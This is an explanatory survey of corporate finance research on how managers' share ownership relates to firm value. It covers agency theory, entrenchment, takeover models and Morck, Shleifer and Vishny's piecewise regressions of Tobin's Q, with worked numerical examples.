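# Managerial share ownership, entrenchment and firm value

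## Managers, shareholders and how firm value is measured

Managerial share ownership is the portion of a company's shares that belongs to the people who run it. In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) found that as directors of large American firms own more of the shares, market value relative to assets first rises, then falls, then rises slightly. The usual interpretation is that a small stake gives managers a reason to look after the other shareholders' money, while a larger one makes managers harder to replace.

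### Owners without control

The owner of a corner shop decides how to run it and keeps the profit. In a large listed company, a few salaried managers make the decisions, while thousands of shareholders have a claim on the profit. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, described this as a split between interests and powers. A child who inherits a business has a large interest in it but almost no power over it, because a guardian with little stake in the business makes the decisions. Means held that a company is controlled by whoever can in practice choose its board of directors, which appoints and oversees the top managers.

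Ownership and control were about as separate as they could be at the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held 0.34% of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7%, and no director had as much as 0.1%. A shareholder that small can ignore the annual election of directors or sign a proxy, a form that hands the vote to a committee picked by the current management. In effect, the managers choose the directors who will oversee them until somebody organises a shareholder revolt.

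Means classified the 200 largest American non-financial companies by who controlled them, and classed 44% of the firms, with 58% of the wealth, as controlled by their own managers. He and Adolf Berle, a law professor, expanded this work into *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the starting point for most later research on the subject. Cheffins (2019), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, points out that Berle and Means had direct evidence that large shareholders were absent for only 21 of the 88 firms they classed as management-controlled. For the rest, they presumed management control in doubtful cases or traced ownership to another company that its own managers controlled. A government inquiry with legal powers to collect the data examined the 200 largest firms as of 1939 and found only 61 with no centre of ownership control.

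Berle and Means were largely right, but early. By 1950, according to a study that Cheffins cites, at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of the voting stock. Institutions such as index funds have since replaced most of the small individual shareholders, but Cheffins argues that these institutions are also passive by default. Still, some large firms always had managers with big stakes, usually founders or their heirs, and this variation makes it possible to compare firms by how much their managers own.

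### The checks on a manager

Economists call the conflict between managers and shareholders an agency problem, because managers act as the shareholders' agents but want different things. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, sort the possible damage into four kinds. Managers may slack, spend company money on comfort and prestige, expand the firm because a bigger one brings them more power and pay, or take money outright, for instance by selling the company their own assets at too high a price (self-dealing).

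The board is the most immediate check on managers because it can dismiss the chief executive, but it does not always want to. If the officers dominate the board, an outside director, meaning one who is not also an executive, risks losing the seat by opposing them. Morck and colleagues add that a director who has no money invested in the firm will be slower to question a bad decision.

In a proxy contest, shareholders dissatisfied with the board can run rival candidates and ask other shareholders for their votes. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. asked the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana to resign. The chairman refused, and denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller, who held 14.5% of the votes, wrote to the other shareholders at considerable personal expense and won with 65% of the votes cast. Means doubted that people with less money and prestige could have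 won with a similar stake. Incumbents can also charge their campaign costs to the company.

In a hostile takeover, the challenger bypasses the board and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders at more than the market price. A bidder who gets enough shares often installs new managers. The threat can discipline managers even when no bid arrives, because a badly run company should have a low share price, which makes it a bargain for anyone who thinks they could run it better. This argument comes from a 1965 article by Henry Manne, reprinted in *The Economic Nature of the Firm* (2009), and depends on share prices closely tracking managerial efficiency. By Ma and Shleifer's count, 143 of the 500 largest American industrial companies lost their independence in the 1980s. *The Market for Corporate Control* (1985), a chapter of the US president's annual economic report, lists ways managers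 resisted takeovers, including lawsuits against the bidder, sales of new stock to friendly investors, and "greenmail", in which the company buys out the bidder at a premium that other shareholders do not get. A challenger can also combine a takeover bid with a proxy fight by having shareholders vote on an acquisition offer. *Takeover bids vs. Proxy Fights in Contests for Corporate Control* (Bebchuk and Hart, 2001) compares this arrangement with each method alone.

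Managers also compete in a job market, where a poor record should make it harder to get their next position. As noted in the 1985 report, this does little about managers who sincerely believe they are doing well, since they see no reason to change course and somebody else has to make them.

Most of the mechanisms that discipline managers depend on shareholder votes. Shareholders elect the board and decide proxy contests by voting, and a takeover bidder must buy enough voting shares to gain control. A manager who personally owns a large block of these shares weakens all three checks.

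### Two rights in one share

An ordinary share carries both cash-flow rights (a claim on a fraction of the firm's profits and sale value) and voting rights. A company could sell these separately, but Grossman and Hart (1987) explain in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control* why it is usually better not to. Their argument depends on private benefits of control, which are the gains from running the firm that other shareholders do not share, such as salary, status, favoured projects and, at worst, the proceeds of self-dealing.

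Suppose a firm is worth $100 million under its present managers, and a raider would reduce its value to $80 million but take $8 million in private benefits. If votes could be bought separately from shares, small shareholders would sell theirs for very little, since one vote hardly ever decides the outcome. The raider could buy a majority of votes for less than $8 million and profit, while the shareholders would lose $20 million. If each vote comes with a share of the cash flows, the raider has to buy half the company to get a majority. That half would cost at least $50 million and be worth only $40 million after the takeover, so the raider would lose $10 million to gain $8 million and has no reason to attempt it.

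Many firms have separated voting control from cash-flow rights. In *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis examine the devices that let someone control a firm with only a small fraction of its cash-flow rights. One is to issue two classes of stock with unequal votes. Morck and colleagues cite a study of 45 such companies in which the top managers held a median of 56.9% of the votes and 24% of the cash flows. Another is the pyramid, in which a person owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of a second company, and so controls the second with about a quarter of its capital. Each further layer halves the stake again. By 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads, with assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million.

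### Alignment and entrenchment

Insider ownership is the percentage of a firm's shares that its officers and directors hold, but studies measure it differently. Morck and colleagues added up the board members' holdings, using a listing that omitted directors who held less than 0.2% of the firm. McConnell and Servaes (1990), in *Additional Evidence on Equity Ownership and Corporate Value*, counted officers as well as directors. Some later studies use only the chief executive's stake.

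The alignment effect, which Morck and colleagues call convergence of interests, is the gain in firm value when managers own more shares and so bear more of the cost of their decisions. Ma and Shleifer give the example of a chief executive who owns 5% of a $1 billion company and is tempted by a prestigious $100 million project that will return nothing. Going ahead would cost the executive $5 million personally, which is a strong deterrent. With a 0.1% stake, the loss would be only $100,000, and the project might well go ahead. The effect is much weaker against theft. An executive with a 5% stake who diverts a dollar gains the whole dollar and loses only five cents as a shareholder, so only a very large stake would deter theft. Ma and Shleifer suggest this is why Berle and Means, who worried most about self-dealing, relied on the law.

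The entrenchment effect is the loss in firm value when managers become harder to discipline or replace. Votes are one source of it. Morck and colleagues also name long tenure, status as the founder and even force of personality, which have little to do with shares. An entrenched manager who owns a lot of stock still bears part of the loss from any waste, so the alignment effect continues. Both effects can operate in the same firm, and a study of ownership and value measures only their net result. Buying more ordinary shares tends to strengthen both, because each share carries a vote as well as a claim on profits.

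### Tobin's Q

To look for that result, researchers need a measure of value they can compare across firms as different as a steelmaker and a newspaper publisher. The usual choice is Tobin's Q, the market value of a firm divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. Suppose a firm's shares are worth $700 million and its debt $200 million, and that rebuilding its plant and restocking its inventories would cost $750 million. Its Q is 900 divided by 750, or 1.2, so investors value the firm at $1.20 for each dollar of physical assets. Replacement cost is hard to estimate, so many later studies divide by the book value of the assets instead. Book value is the figure in the company's accounts, and it can be far from what the assets would cost today.

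If better managers come in and the shares rise to $775 million, Q rises to 1.3. It also rises to 1.3 if the same mediocre managers happen to hold a patent that investors think is worth $75 million. Patents, brands and monopoly pricing power all raise the market value in the numerator without adding to the plant and inventories in the denominator. Morck and colleagues conceded that Q is "a very noisy signal of management performance". In their data, the three firms whose boards owned between 60% and 65% of the shares had an average Q of 1.46, but Dow Jones was at 2.58 and the other two averaged about 0.9. Researchers try to reduce the noise by controlling for research spending, advertising, debt, size and industry, but this removes only the differences that those figures capture.

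### How a regression can describe a curve

A regression finds the numbers that make a formula fit the data as closely as possible. A straight line has only one slope, so if firm value rises and then falls as managers own more shares, the best-fitting line may be nearly flat and hide the pattern. Researchers in this field have mostly used two ways of letting the line bend.

The piecewise linear form, which Morck and colleagues used, joins several straight segments at set turning points:

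Q = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

x₁ is the part of insider ownership up to 5%, x₂ the part between 5% and 25%, and x₃ the part above 25%. A board with 27% therefore has x₁ = 5, x₂ = 20 and x₃ = 2. Each b is the slope of its own segment. With invented values of 0.8 for a, and slopes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.005 per percentage point, Q is 0.8 at zero ownership, rises to 1.0 at 5%, falls to 0.8 at 25% and reaches 0.81 at 27%. Researchers estimate the slopes from the data but have to choose the turning points themselves. Morck and colleagues admitted that theory gave little support for 5% and 25%, and chose them mostly because they fitted best among the pairs they tried.

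McConnell and Servaes mainly used a quadratic form:

Q = a + bx + cx²

If b is positive and c negative, the curve is a single hump with its peak at x = −b/(2c). For 1976 they estimated b at 1.2145 and c at −1.2304, with ownership as a fraction, which puts the peak at about 49%. A quadratic doesn't require anyone to choose a turning point in advance, but it restricts the shape of the curve. It turns only once, so it cannot show value rising, falling and rising again, and it must be symmetric about its peak. Because most firms have low insider ownership, the many observations at the left of the graph also help to determine the curve at the right, where there are few.

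Neither form can show that ownership causes the differences in value. A company that does well may give its managers more stock as a bonus, in which case value drives ownership. A founder's brilliant idea may both make the firm valuable and leave the founder with a large share of it. The bias can also run the other way. Managers with limited savings can afford a big percentage of a company only when its shares are cheap, which would make high ownership go with low value even if the managers did nothing wrong. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1983 that competition pushes each firm towards the ownership structure that suits it, and concluded that ownership and profitability should be unrelated. Economists call these problems endogeneity, and later researchers tried several remedies. Studying sudden changes in ownership would be a cleaner test, but as Morck and colleagues noted, large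 changes are rare outside fights for control, when much else about the firm may be changing too.

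## Why ownership should first help and then harm: theories of 1976 to 1988

### Paying for one's own comforts

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, begin with a manager who owns an entire company. The manager may spend company money on personal benefits, such as thick carpets or overpriced supplies bought from friends, but every dollar comes out of the manager's own wealth. The spending therefore stops once another dollar would bring the manager less than a dollar's worth of benefit. If the manager sells some of the shares and keeps a fraction a, each dollar spent this way costs the manager only a × $1, because the other shareholders pay the rest. A manager who keeps 95% goes on spending until the last dollar brings 95 cents' worth of benefit, while one who keeps 5% goes on until it brings only five cents' worth.

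For a single perk that is worth b to the manager and costs the firm c, the manager takes it whenever

b > a × c

Suppose a company jet would cost the firm $10 million and be worth $2 million to the manager. A manager who owns 5% of the shares bears $500,000 of the cost and orders the jet. At 15%, the manager's part of the cost is $1.5 million, which is still less than the jet is worth to the manager. At 20%, it reaches $2 million and the manager no longer gains from the jet, so a manager who owns 20% or more refuses it.

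Managers give up other perks at other levels of ownership. A perk worth two cents to the manager for each dollar it costs the firm disappears at 2% ownership, and one worth 60 cents lasts until 60%. Firm value therefore never falls as the stake grows, but the shape of the rise depends on which perks are common. If managers barely enjoy most of the waste, a small stake removes nearly all of it and the curve flattens early. Jensen and Meckling were fairly confident about the direction of their cost curves, but thought the shapes could be determined only from evidence.

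They also doubted that perks were the main problem. They thought it more likely that a manager with a shrinking stake stops looking for profitable new ventures, or avoids them because learning a new technology is a lot of trouble. The same arithmetic applies, since the manager does all of the extra work for a fraction a of the extra profit.

The paper's main theorem is that the owner who sells the shares bears this loss, not the buyers. Say the company is worth $100 million without the jet, and its founder wants to sell 90% of it and stay on as manager. Buyers who trusted the founder not to buy the jet would pay $90 million. Buyers who can do the calculation above know that a manager with 10% will order the jet, which makes the company worth $90 million, so they pay 90% of that, or $81 million. The founder ends up with $81 million in cash, shares worth $9 million and a jet worth $2 million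 to the founder, a total of $92 million. A founder who could make a believable promise not to buy the jet would have $100 million, and so would spend up to $8 million on audits or contractual limits that made the promise believable. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what shareholders spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on such guarantees, and the loss that remains after both.

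Founders sell anyway, because they need capital or do not want all their wealth in one company. Low ownership can therefore coincide with low value even though everyone agreed to the terms and nobody cheated.

In this model the curve only rises, because outside shares are assumed to carry no votes. The manager keeps the job whether he holds 90% of the shares or 1%, so a bigger stake changes only his incentive. Near the end of the paper, Jensen and Meckling consider what happens if outside shares do vote. The manager would then worry about selling so many shares that the outsiders could fire him. Jensen and Meckling leave that problem to future work.

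### Votes and a safe job

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, instead asked how companies survive when the people who run them own few shares. They split every business decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and judging the result. They argued that large companies survive by dividing these steps between managers, who propose and carry out decisions, and the board, which approves them and judges the results. Hostile takeovers are a last resort if the board fails.

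In a small firm, one or two people may know everything that matters, so dividing the four steps among more people would be wasteful. Such firms have few outside investors to protect, because the people who make the decisions own the business, perhaps with relatives and close associates. Outsiders have little protection when they own much of a company and one person does all four steps. Fama and Jensen expected a large company dominated by one manager to lose ground to its competitors. They also thought such companies were rarer than they appear, since many apparently dominant executives are simply good at working with their boards, and the press regularly reports boards removing those who are not.

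Morck and colleagues add the argument that owning shares can make a manager's job safe, and they credit the underlying point to Fama and Jensen and to Demsetz. Takeovers, competition and the job market may discipline a manager with a small stake, even though the stake gives little incentive. A manager with a substantial block may have enough votes to guarantee the job at an attractive salary, and can then pursue goals other than firm value.

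Fama and Jensen identified a separate drawback of high ownership. Managers with most of their wealth in one company cannot spread their risks, so they tend to turn down risky projects that would have lowered the company's costs. The firm also has to choose its managers partly for their wealth and willingness to take risks instead of their skill. These problems could reduce firm value at high ownership even if the board could dismiss the manager at will, so a fall in value among firms with large insider stakes is not by itself evidence of entrenchment.

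Demsetz (1983), in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, gives the best example. In his later years Henry Ford was stubborn and inflexible, and his lieutenants could only watch as the company declined. Demsetz argues that Ford stayed in charge only because he owned the company, and that shareholders in a public corporation would probably not have put up with him for so long.

Demsetz adds that owners who manage may consume more at work than hired managers do. For example, an owner who enjoys working among people of the same religion may hire less productive workers to do so. If the owner retires and hires a manager with the same taste, the owner is no longer at the office to enjoy the company but still bears the lower profits. The owner will then either look for a less prejudiced manager or insist on paying this one much less. But scattered shareholders find it expensive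 to monitor managers, which works in the opposite direction. Demsetz does not settle which of the two forces is stronger.

Ford's case fits Jensen and Meckling's model better than it first appears to. A sole owner who runs the business badly for the pleasure of dominating people bears the whole loss in the firm's market value, because there are no outside shareholders. The conflict arises when an owner holds, say, 60% of a company with one vote per share. That owner is just as impossible to remove, but other shareholders bear 40% of the loss.

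### What a bidder has to buy

The 1983 arguments imply that value can fall over some range of ownership, but they give no way to work out where. Stulz (1988), in *Managerial control of voting rights*, derived a definite curve by focusing on one check on managers, the hostile takeover. As McConnell and Servaes summarise the model, when managers own more, a bidder has to pay a higher premium over the market price and is less likely to succeed.

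The first step is arithmetic. A bidder needs half the votes, and the manager, who holds a fraction a, will not sell. All the votes have to come from the remaining 1 − a, so the bidder must win over

0.5 / (1 − a)

of the outsiders' shares. That is 50% of them if the manager owns nothing, 56% if the manager owns 10%, and 71% at 30%. At 50% the bidder would need every last outside share, and even that would only produce a tie.

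Second, shareholders differ in the price they will accept. Some will sell for slightly more than the market price, while others hold out for much more, perhaps because a sale would bring a large tax bill or because they think the company is worth more. A bidder who needs a larger fraction of them to sell has to persuade more reluctant shareholders, and so has to offer a higher price.

Third, a higher price deters bidders who expect only a modest gain from the takeover. Shareholders get more if a bid succeeds, but a successful bid is less likely. The prospect of a takeover raises the share price by roughly the premium multiplied by the chance of getting it.

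To illustrate how the product behaves, suppose the necessary premium is 60% times the square of the fraction that the bidder needs, and the highest premium a bidder would pay is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 60%.

| Manager's stake | Outside shares the bidder needs | Premium | Chance of success | Premium × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 15% | 75% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 56% | 19% | 69% | 12.8% |
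| 20% | 63% | 23% | 61% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 71% | 31% | 49% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 83% | 42% | 31% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The product of the premium and the chance of success rises as long as the premium grows by a larger percentage than the chance of success shrinks. In this example, the two percentages are equal at a stake of just over 29%, where the product peaks. The peak must come before 50%, because at 50% the chance of success is zero, which makes the product zero too. Since the product cannot be negative, this is also its minimum. Above 50%, a manager cannot become any safer from a bid, so the product stays at zero and the line is flat.

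The minimum at 50% depends much less on the example's assumptions than the rise at low ownership does. If the premium in this example were proportional to the fraction needed, rather than to its square, the product would be highest at zero ownership and would only fall as ownership increased. Whether a small stake helps therefore depends on how strongly outside shareholders resist selling, which is hard to observe.

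Under this mechanism, value first rises with the manager's stake because the manager's refusal to sell forces bidders to pay the other shareholders more. This differs from the alignment effect because the manager need not run the company any better as the stake grows. A finding that value first rises and then falls therefore fits both a theory in which ownership improves management and one in which management never changes.

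Managers can move along this curve without buying shares. If a manager holds 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the company borrows money to buy back 50 million from outsiders, the manager's share of the votes rises from 10% to 20%. Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Control Contests and Capital Structure*, modelled how a company's debt affects whether a challenger tries a proxy fight or a tender offer (a direct bid for the shares), and how the contest turns out. They predicted that the target's share price rises less after a successful proxy fight than after a successful tender offer. Israel (1991), in *Capital Structure and the Market for Corporate Control*, described a trade-off for debt that closely resembles Stulz's for votes: more debt makes an acquisition less likely but gives the target's shareholders a larger part of the gain. Neither paper was written to explain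 how firm value changes with managers' ownership.

### Willing to leave, able to refuse

The bid at 50% fails only because the manager will not sell. Yet a manager with half the shares stands to gain more than anyone else from a better successor, because the manager can keep the shares after losing the job and profit if the company improves. As the stake grows, the manager therefore has more power to refuse to leave but less desire to do so.

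The following example is invented and comes from none of these papers. Replacing the manager would add $50 million to the value of the company, and the job, with its salary and status, is worth $30 million to the manager. With a 10% stake, the manager would gain $5 million on the shares and lose $30 million, so naturally resists. At 40% the gain on the shares is $20 million, which is still not enough. At 60% it reaches $30 million and covers the loss of the job, and from there up the manager goes willingly. In general, the manager leaves willingly once

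a ≥ value of the job / gain from replacement

The calculation also depends on the level of ownership at which the manager's votes can block removal. This example uses 30%, because Morck and colleagues cite a 1979 finding that no firm whose insiders owned more than that had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover. Below 30%, the manager wants to stay but others can force him out. Above 60%, he is willing to leave. Between 30% and 60%, ownership harms the other shareholders because the manager wants to stay and nobody can remove him. At 45%, for instance, they miss out on $27.5 million so that he can keep a job worth $30 million.

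Managers with the smallest stakes have the strongest motive to resist replacement. The manager with 10% would be $25 million worse off after being replaced, and the manager with 45% only $7.5 million. Entrenchment would therefore decline steadily as ownership rose if it depended only on motive. But over the middle of the range, entrenchment increases with ownership because managers gain votes they can use to resist. When Jensen and Meckling's effect at low levels of ownership is included, firm value rises, falls and then rises again as ownership increases.

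That shape is not inevitable, because the harmful range can shrink or disappear. If the job is worth only $10 million to the manager, he or she will leave willingly at a stake of 20% or more, before having the votes to block anything. Shleifer and Vishny (1989) mention a similar case in *Management Entrenchment*, where some founders and large shareholders close to retirement may sell to somebody who can run the firm better, just to get the extra value. If the job is worth more than $50 million, however, even a sole owner will stay.

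The other shareholders could also pay the manager to leave. With a 40% stake, the manager would lose a net $10 million by leaving. A severance payment of slightly more than $16.7 million would cover that loss, since the manager bears 40% of the payment as a shareholder, and the others would still come out about $20 million ahead. Such a deal is possible whenever replacement adds more than the job is worth to the manager, so blocking power may make the wrong manager's departure expensive without preventing it. In practice, Shleifer and Vishny note, resentment among other employees and lawsuits from shareholders who suspect self-dealing limit what boards can pay.

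A more awkward problem is that the manager acts on a personal estimate of that $50 million, and many bad managers think they are good. If this one believes a successor would destroy $20 million of value, owning more shares makes leaving look worse. With 60% of the shares, the manager expects to lose $12 million on them as well as the job. Ownership gives managers a reason to do what they think is best for the company, but it doesn't make their judgment any better.

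### Making oneself hard to replace

Managers with hardly any votes can also entrench themselves. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a railway executive whose company has spare cash. Shareholders would do better if the company paid the cash out as dividends, but the executive becomes harder to replace if it is spent on upgrading the railway. The more money the company has tied up in railways, the more it needs someone with this executive's knowledge of them.

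In their model a manager's pay depends on the gap between what the firm earns under this manager and what it would earn under the best available replacement. A manager with a stake a then cares about

a × firm value + (1 − a) × pay

where firm value is measured before subtracting the manager's pay. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the upgrade costs $100 million and brings in $90 million under the present manager but only $70 million under a replacement. It loses $10 million. It also widens the gap between the two managers by $20 million, and if the manager can bargain for a quarter of that, pay goes up by $5 million. The manager's net gain is $5 million minus a × $15 million, which is positive for any stake below one third. So a manager with 2% of the shares approves the upgrade, and a manager with 40% pays the dividend.

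The board may later realise that the upgrade was a mistake, but by then the company has spent the $100 million. Dismissing the manager would cost another $20 million, so even a conscientious board keeps him or her. The investment protects the manager only if it is hard to undo, like a specialised plant that can't be turned back into cash without a large loss. Hiring loyal workers gives little protection because a successor can fire them.

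Personal relationships can have the same effect. Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. According to Shleifer and Vishny, such ties might explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps when an executive suddenly dies, even though firing the same executive would have been a bad idea. A fired executive can take the relationships along, but when an executive dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer has to pay for them.

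In this model ownership is a remedy for entrenchment. Shleifer and Vishny note that only the manager's stake limits these investments in their main equation, though they expect that in practice a board or a hostile bidder would eventually step in. The curve rises for the same reason as Jensen and Meckling's: a manager with more shares bears more of the cost of the waste. But Shleifer and Vishny restrict the model to managers who own little and want to stay, and they leave out the votes that come with a large stake. They also cite a conjecture by Harry and Linda DeAngelo that shareholders might benefit from giving managers voting control or generous severance terms, because a manager with a safe job has less need to build unnecessary railways. If that is right, voting control protects bad managers but also removes one reason to manage badly, so its net effect on value could be positive or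 negative.

Protecting managers from shareholders might even benefit the firm. When Google created a class of non-voting shares, it argued that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities for quarterly results. The theory Fisman and colleagues present in *Do the right thing* allows for both this possibility and the usual view that entrenchment hurts performance. If shareholders push for the wrong things, a manager with enough votes to ignore them could raise the firm's value.

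Morck and colleagues noted before presenting their estimates that, with so many forces at work, theory does not determine where the curve should turn. A manager with a large stake may still be insecure in the job if there is another big shareholder or an active group of outside directors. Entrenchment may also reach its maximum well below 50% ownership, after which additional shares add only to the alignment effect. They therefore called their paper as much a description of the data as a test of any theory.

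## The first estimates, 1988 to 1990

### Large boards and small stakes

Morck and colleagues took their ownership figures from a December 1980 directory that listed the large shareholders of 456 firms in the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the largest American industrial companies. They could not calculate Q for 85 of these firms, mostly because the value of long-term debt was hard to establish, which left 371. The excluded firms looked similar to the rest, with boards that owned 12.0% on average, compared with 10.6% in the remaining firms.

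The 10.6% average is a poor guide to the typical firm. The median board owned about 3.4%, and in 103 firms the directors together held no more than 1%. A fifth of the boards held more than 20%, but only 14 held more than half. Before any adjustment, and with some of the narrower groups at high ownership merged, Q looked like this:

| Board's stake | Firms | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| No director above 0.2% | 46 | 0.71 |
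| Up to 5% | 171 | 0.88 |
| 5–10% | 38 | 1.00 |
| 10–15% | 27 | 0.89 |
| 15–20% | 15 | 0.99 |
| 20–25% | 22 | 0.76 |
| 25–35% | 15 | 0.62 |
| 35–40% | 11 | 1.06 |
| 40–50% | 12 | 0.66 |
| Over 50% | 14 | 0.69 |

Q is higher where boards own between 5% and 20% of the shares than where they own less. It is lower again above 20%, except for a jump at 35–40%. That jump comes from two firms, Hewlett-Packard with a Q of 3.21 and the drug company Searle with 1.72. The other nine firms in that range averaged about 0.75. A fair comparison therefore has to account for each firm's industry.

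### The three slopes

Morck and colleagues fitted their three-segment line with controls for research spending, advertising, long-term debt and firm size, and gave each industry its own baseline. They sorted the 371 firms into roughly 80 industries, so the regression mainly compares each firm with a handful of others in the same business. Ownership is measured as a fraction, so a slope of 6.17 means that Q rises by 0.0617 for each additional percentage point of ownership.

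| Board ownership | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 6.17 | 2.04 |
| 5–25% | −1.60 | 0.64 |
| Over 25% | 0.794 | 0.405 |

A standard error indicates how far an estimate could easily be off by chance. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, because chance would produce an estimate that large less than one time in twenty if the true slope were zero. The first two slopes easily pass this test, and the third barely passes.

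Compared with a firm whose board owns nothing, the slopes imply these changes in Q:

At 5%: 0.05 × 6.17 = +0.31

At 25%: 0.31 − 0.20 × 1.60 = −0.01

At 65%: −0.01 + 0.40 × 0.794 = +0.31

Investors thus value a firm whose board owns 25% about as highly, relative to its assets, as one whose board owns nothing. Q returns to its level at 5% ownership only when the board owns about 65%, and only four firms in the sample had boards that owned more.

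The first rise is suspiciously large. At the average Q of 0.85, a company with $1 billion of assets would have a market value of $850 million, and increasing the directors' stake from nothing to 5% would add $310 million. Morck and colleagues called this "an extremely large magnitude" and thought some of it might come from successful firms handing out more stock. The estimate is also imprecise. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.1 to 0.5 for the gain in Q at 5% ownership.

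The evidence for the final rise is weaker. It depends on the 52 firms whose boards owned more than 25%, and it appears only with controls. When Morck and colleagues ran the regression without them, the first two slopes hardly changed (5.74 and −1.40), but the third was −0.05, practically flat. Board ownership alone explained about 2% of the variation in Q. With controls, the regression explained nearly 60%, so most of the difference in value between firms has nothing to do with how much their boards own.

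### Where the curve turns

Morck and colleagues had some reasons besides fit for placing the turning points at 5% and 25%. American securities rules require owners to disclose a stake once it reaches 5%. The 1979 takeover study mentioned earlier put the stake beyond which hostile bids do not succeed at 20% to 30%, a range that includes 25%. But they chose this pair mostly for its fit, so it matters how much worse the other pairs fit.

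The differences in fit were small. The chosen model explained 59.5% of the variation in Q, and the worst of the three-segment alternatives, with its first turn at 2.5%, explained 58.8%. Moving the first turn to 7.5% gave 59.3%. The line rose, fell and rose again in every version, which supports the general shape. But the slope of the middle segment ranged from −0.80 to −2.82, and the final rise was no longer statistically significant when the second turn was at 15% or 20%.

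Choosing turning points by fit also makes the results look more certain than they are. The standard errors are calculated as if 5% and 25% had been fixed before seeing the data, so they don't account for the chance that a different pair would have fit best in another sample of firms.

Morck and colleagues also fitted a line with eight segments, which better shows where Q fell. After the initial rise to 5%, Q fell by 0.19 between 5% and 10% and by another 0.04 by 15%, rose by 0.24 by 20%, and then fell by 0.54 between 20% and 25%. Q was therefore about the same at 20% as at 5%, and the whole net decline came between 20% and 25%, a range with only 22 firms. Of the eight slopes, only the initial rise and this last drop were significant. The data are therefore compatible with either a steady decline from 5% or a plateau that ends around 20%.

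The results in an earlier draft of the study somewhat favour the plateau. In *Management Ownership and Corporate Performance*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1986) sorted the same 371 boards into bands instead of fitting slopes. With the same kinds of controls, Q was 0.20 higher where the board owned up to 5% than in firms where no director had a reportable stake, 0.29 higher at 5–20%, and 0.16 higher above 20%. The case for entrenchment rests on the drop from the middle band to the top one, which was only 1.6 times its standard error. When they tried other dividing lines, they found a significant decline that began between 15% and 20% and was essentially complete by 25%.

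The bands are consistent with a peak at 5%, because each band averages over everything inside it, and a line that peaks at 5% will look fairly high on both sides. Still, the published version is much more definite than the draft. Morck and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that the slopes gave "much stronger" results than the bands, and took this as a sign that slopes suited the data better. A sceptic could equally say that the finding depends on the choice of method.

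### Checks on the sample and on profits

The pattern held up better when Morck and colleagues changed the sample of firms or the controls. Very large companies with almost no board ownership might perform badly because they are too big for anyone to challenge, which would make performance falsely appear to rise with ownership at low levels. Leaving out the 46 firms with no reportable stakes reduced the first slope to 5.11, but it was still significant. Leaving out 23 oil companies made all three slopes slightly steeper. Adding each firm's workforce growth as a control, in case managers own more of young and fast-growing companies, changed little.

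They also checked whether managers hold large percentages only in companies cheap enough for them to afford. If so, large stakes should also be more common in firms with fewer assets, but among boards that owned at least 5%, the correlation between ownership and the firm's assets was −0.02.

They had ownership data for only one year, so they tested the stability of the result by combining the 1980 stakes with Q for 1979 and 1981. The slopes were much the same, although the final rise was not significant for 1981. This is a weak test, because the firms are the same and those valued highly in one year are usually valued highly in the next.

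The pattern was weaker in profits than in Q. For the 315 firms with the necessary figures, Morck and colleagues replaced Q with the profit rate, meaning cash flow after depreciation divided by the replacement cost of assets. Firms whose boards owned 5% had profit rates 1.6 percentage points higher than firms with negligible board ownership, a large difference when the average was 5.5%. But the estimated fall between 5% and 25% was only slightly larger than its standard error, and the profit rate did not rise beyond 25%. If entrenched managers waste money, some of the waste should reduce current profits. Q also reflects investors' expectations about later years, so expected future waste might be lowering it, but the profit figures give little support to the entrenchment explanation.

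These estimates help to explain an earlier null result. In 1985 Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn found no relation between profit rates and the concentration of ownership. Morck and colleagues attributed this to Demsetz and Lehn's fitting a straight line, and showed that a straight line fitted to their own data was also flat.

### What protects a director with 5%?

If the fall in firm value really begins at 5%, votes cannot be the main cause, because, as Morck and colleagues pointed out, a stake of 5% to 10% is probably too small to win a proxy contest or elect a director single-handed. They suggested that larger board stakes tend to go with other sources of entrenchment, such as a founder in charge or a long tenure, and with boards dominated by the managers' subordinates. They expected little further entrenchment beyond 25% to 30%, which would explain the final rise in value.

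This explanation is consistent with entrenchment, but it makes the estimates a weaker measure of the effect of share ownership. If founders are secure in their jobs because they are founders, selling half their shares would not make them easier to remove, and a hired manager who bought the same number would not become more secure. The middle slope would then describe the sort of person who owns 20% of a large company, and would not show what happens when someone's stake grows from 5% to 20%. But a plateau that ends at 20% would make a role for voting power more plausible, because firm value would then start to fall close to the level of ownership at which hostile bids stop succeeding.

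Morck and colleagues tested the founder explanation directly. In 88 of the 371 firms, a member of the founding family was one of the two top officers. Having a family member in one of these posts was associated with a Q that was 0.147 lower among companies incorporated before 1950, even after controlling for the size of the board's stake, and 0.467 higher among those incorporated in 1950 or later. They interpret this to mean that a founder's talent is worth a lot to a young company, while in an old one the founder, or more often a descendant, holds the company back, and nobody can stop it.

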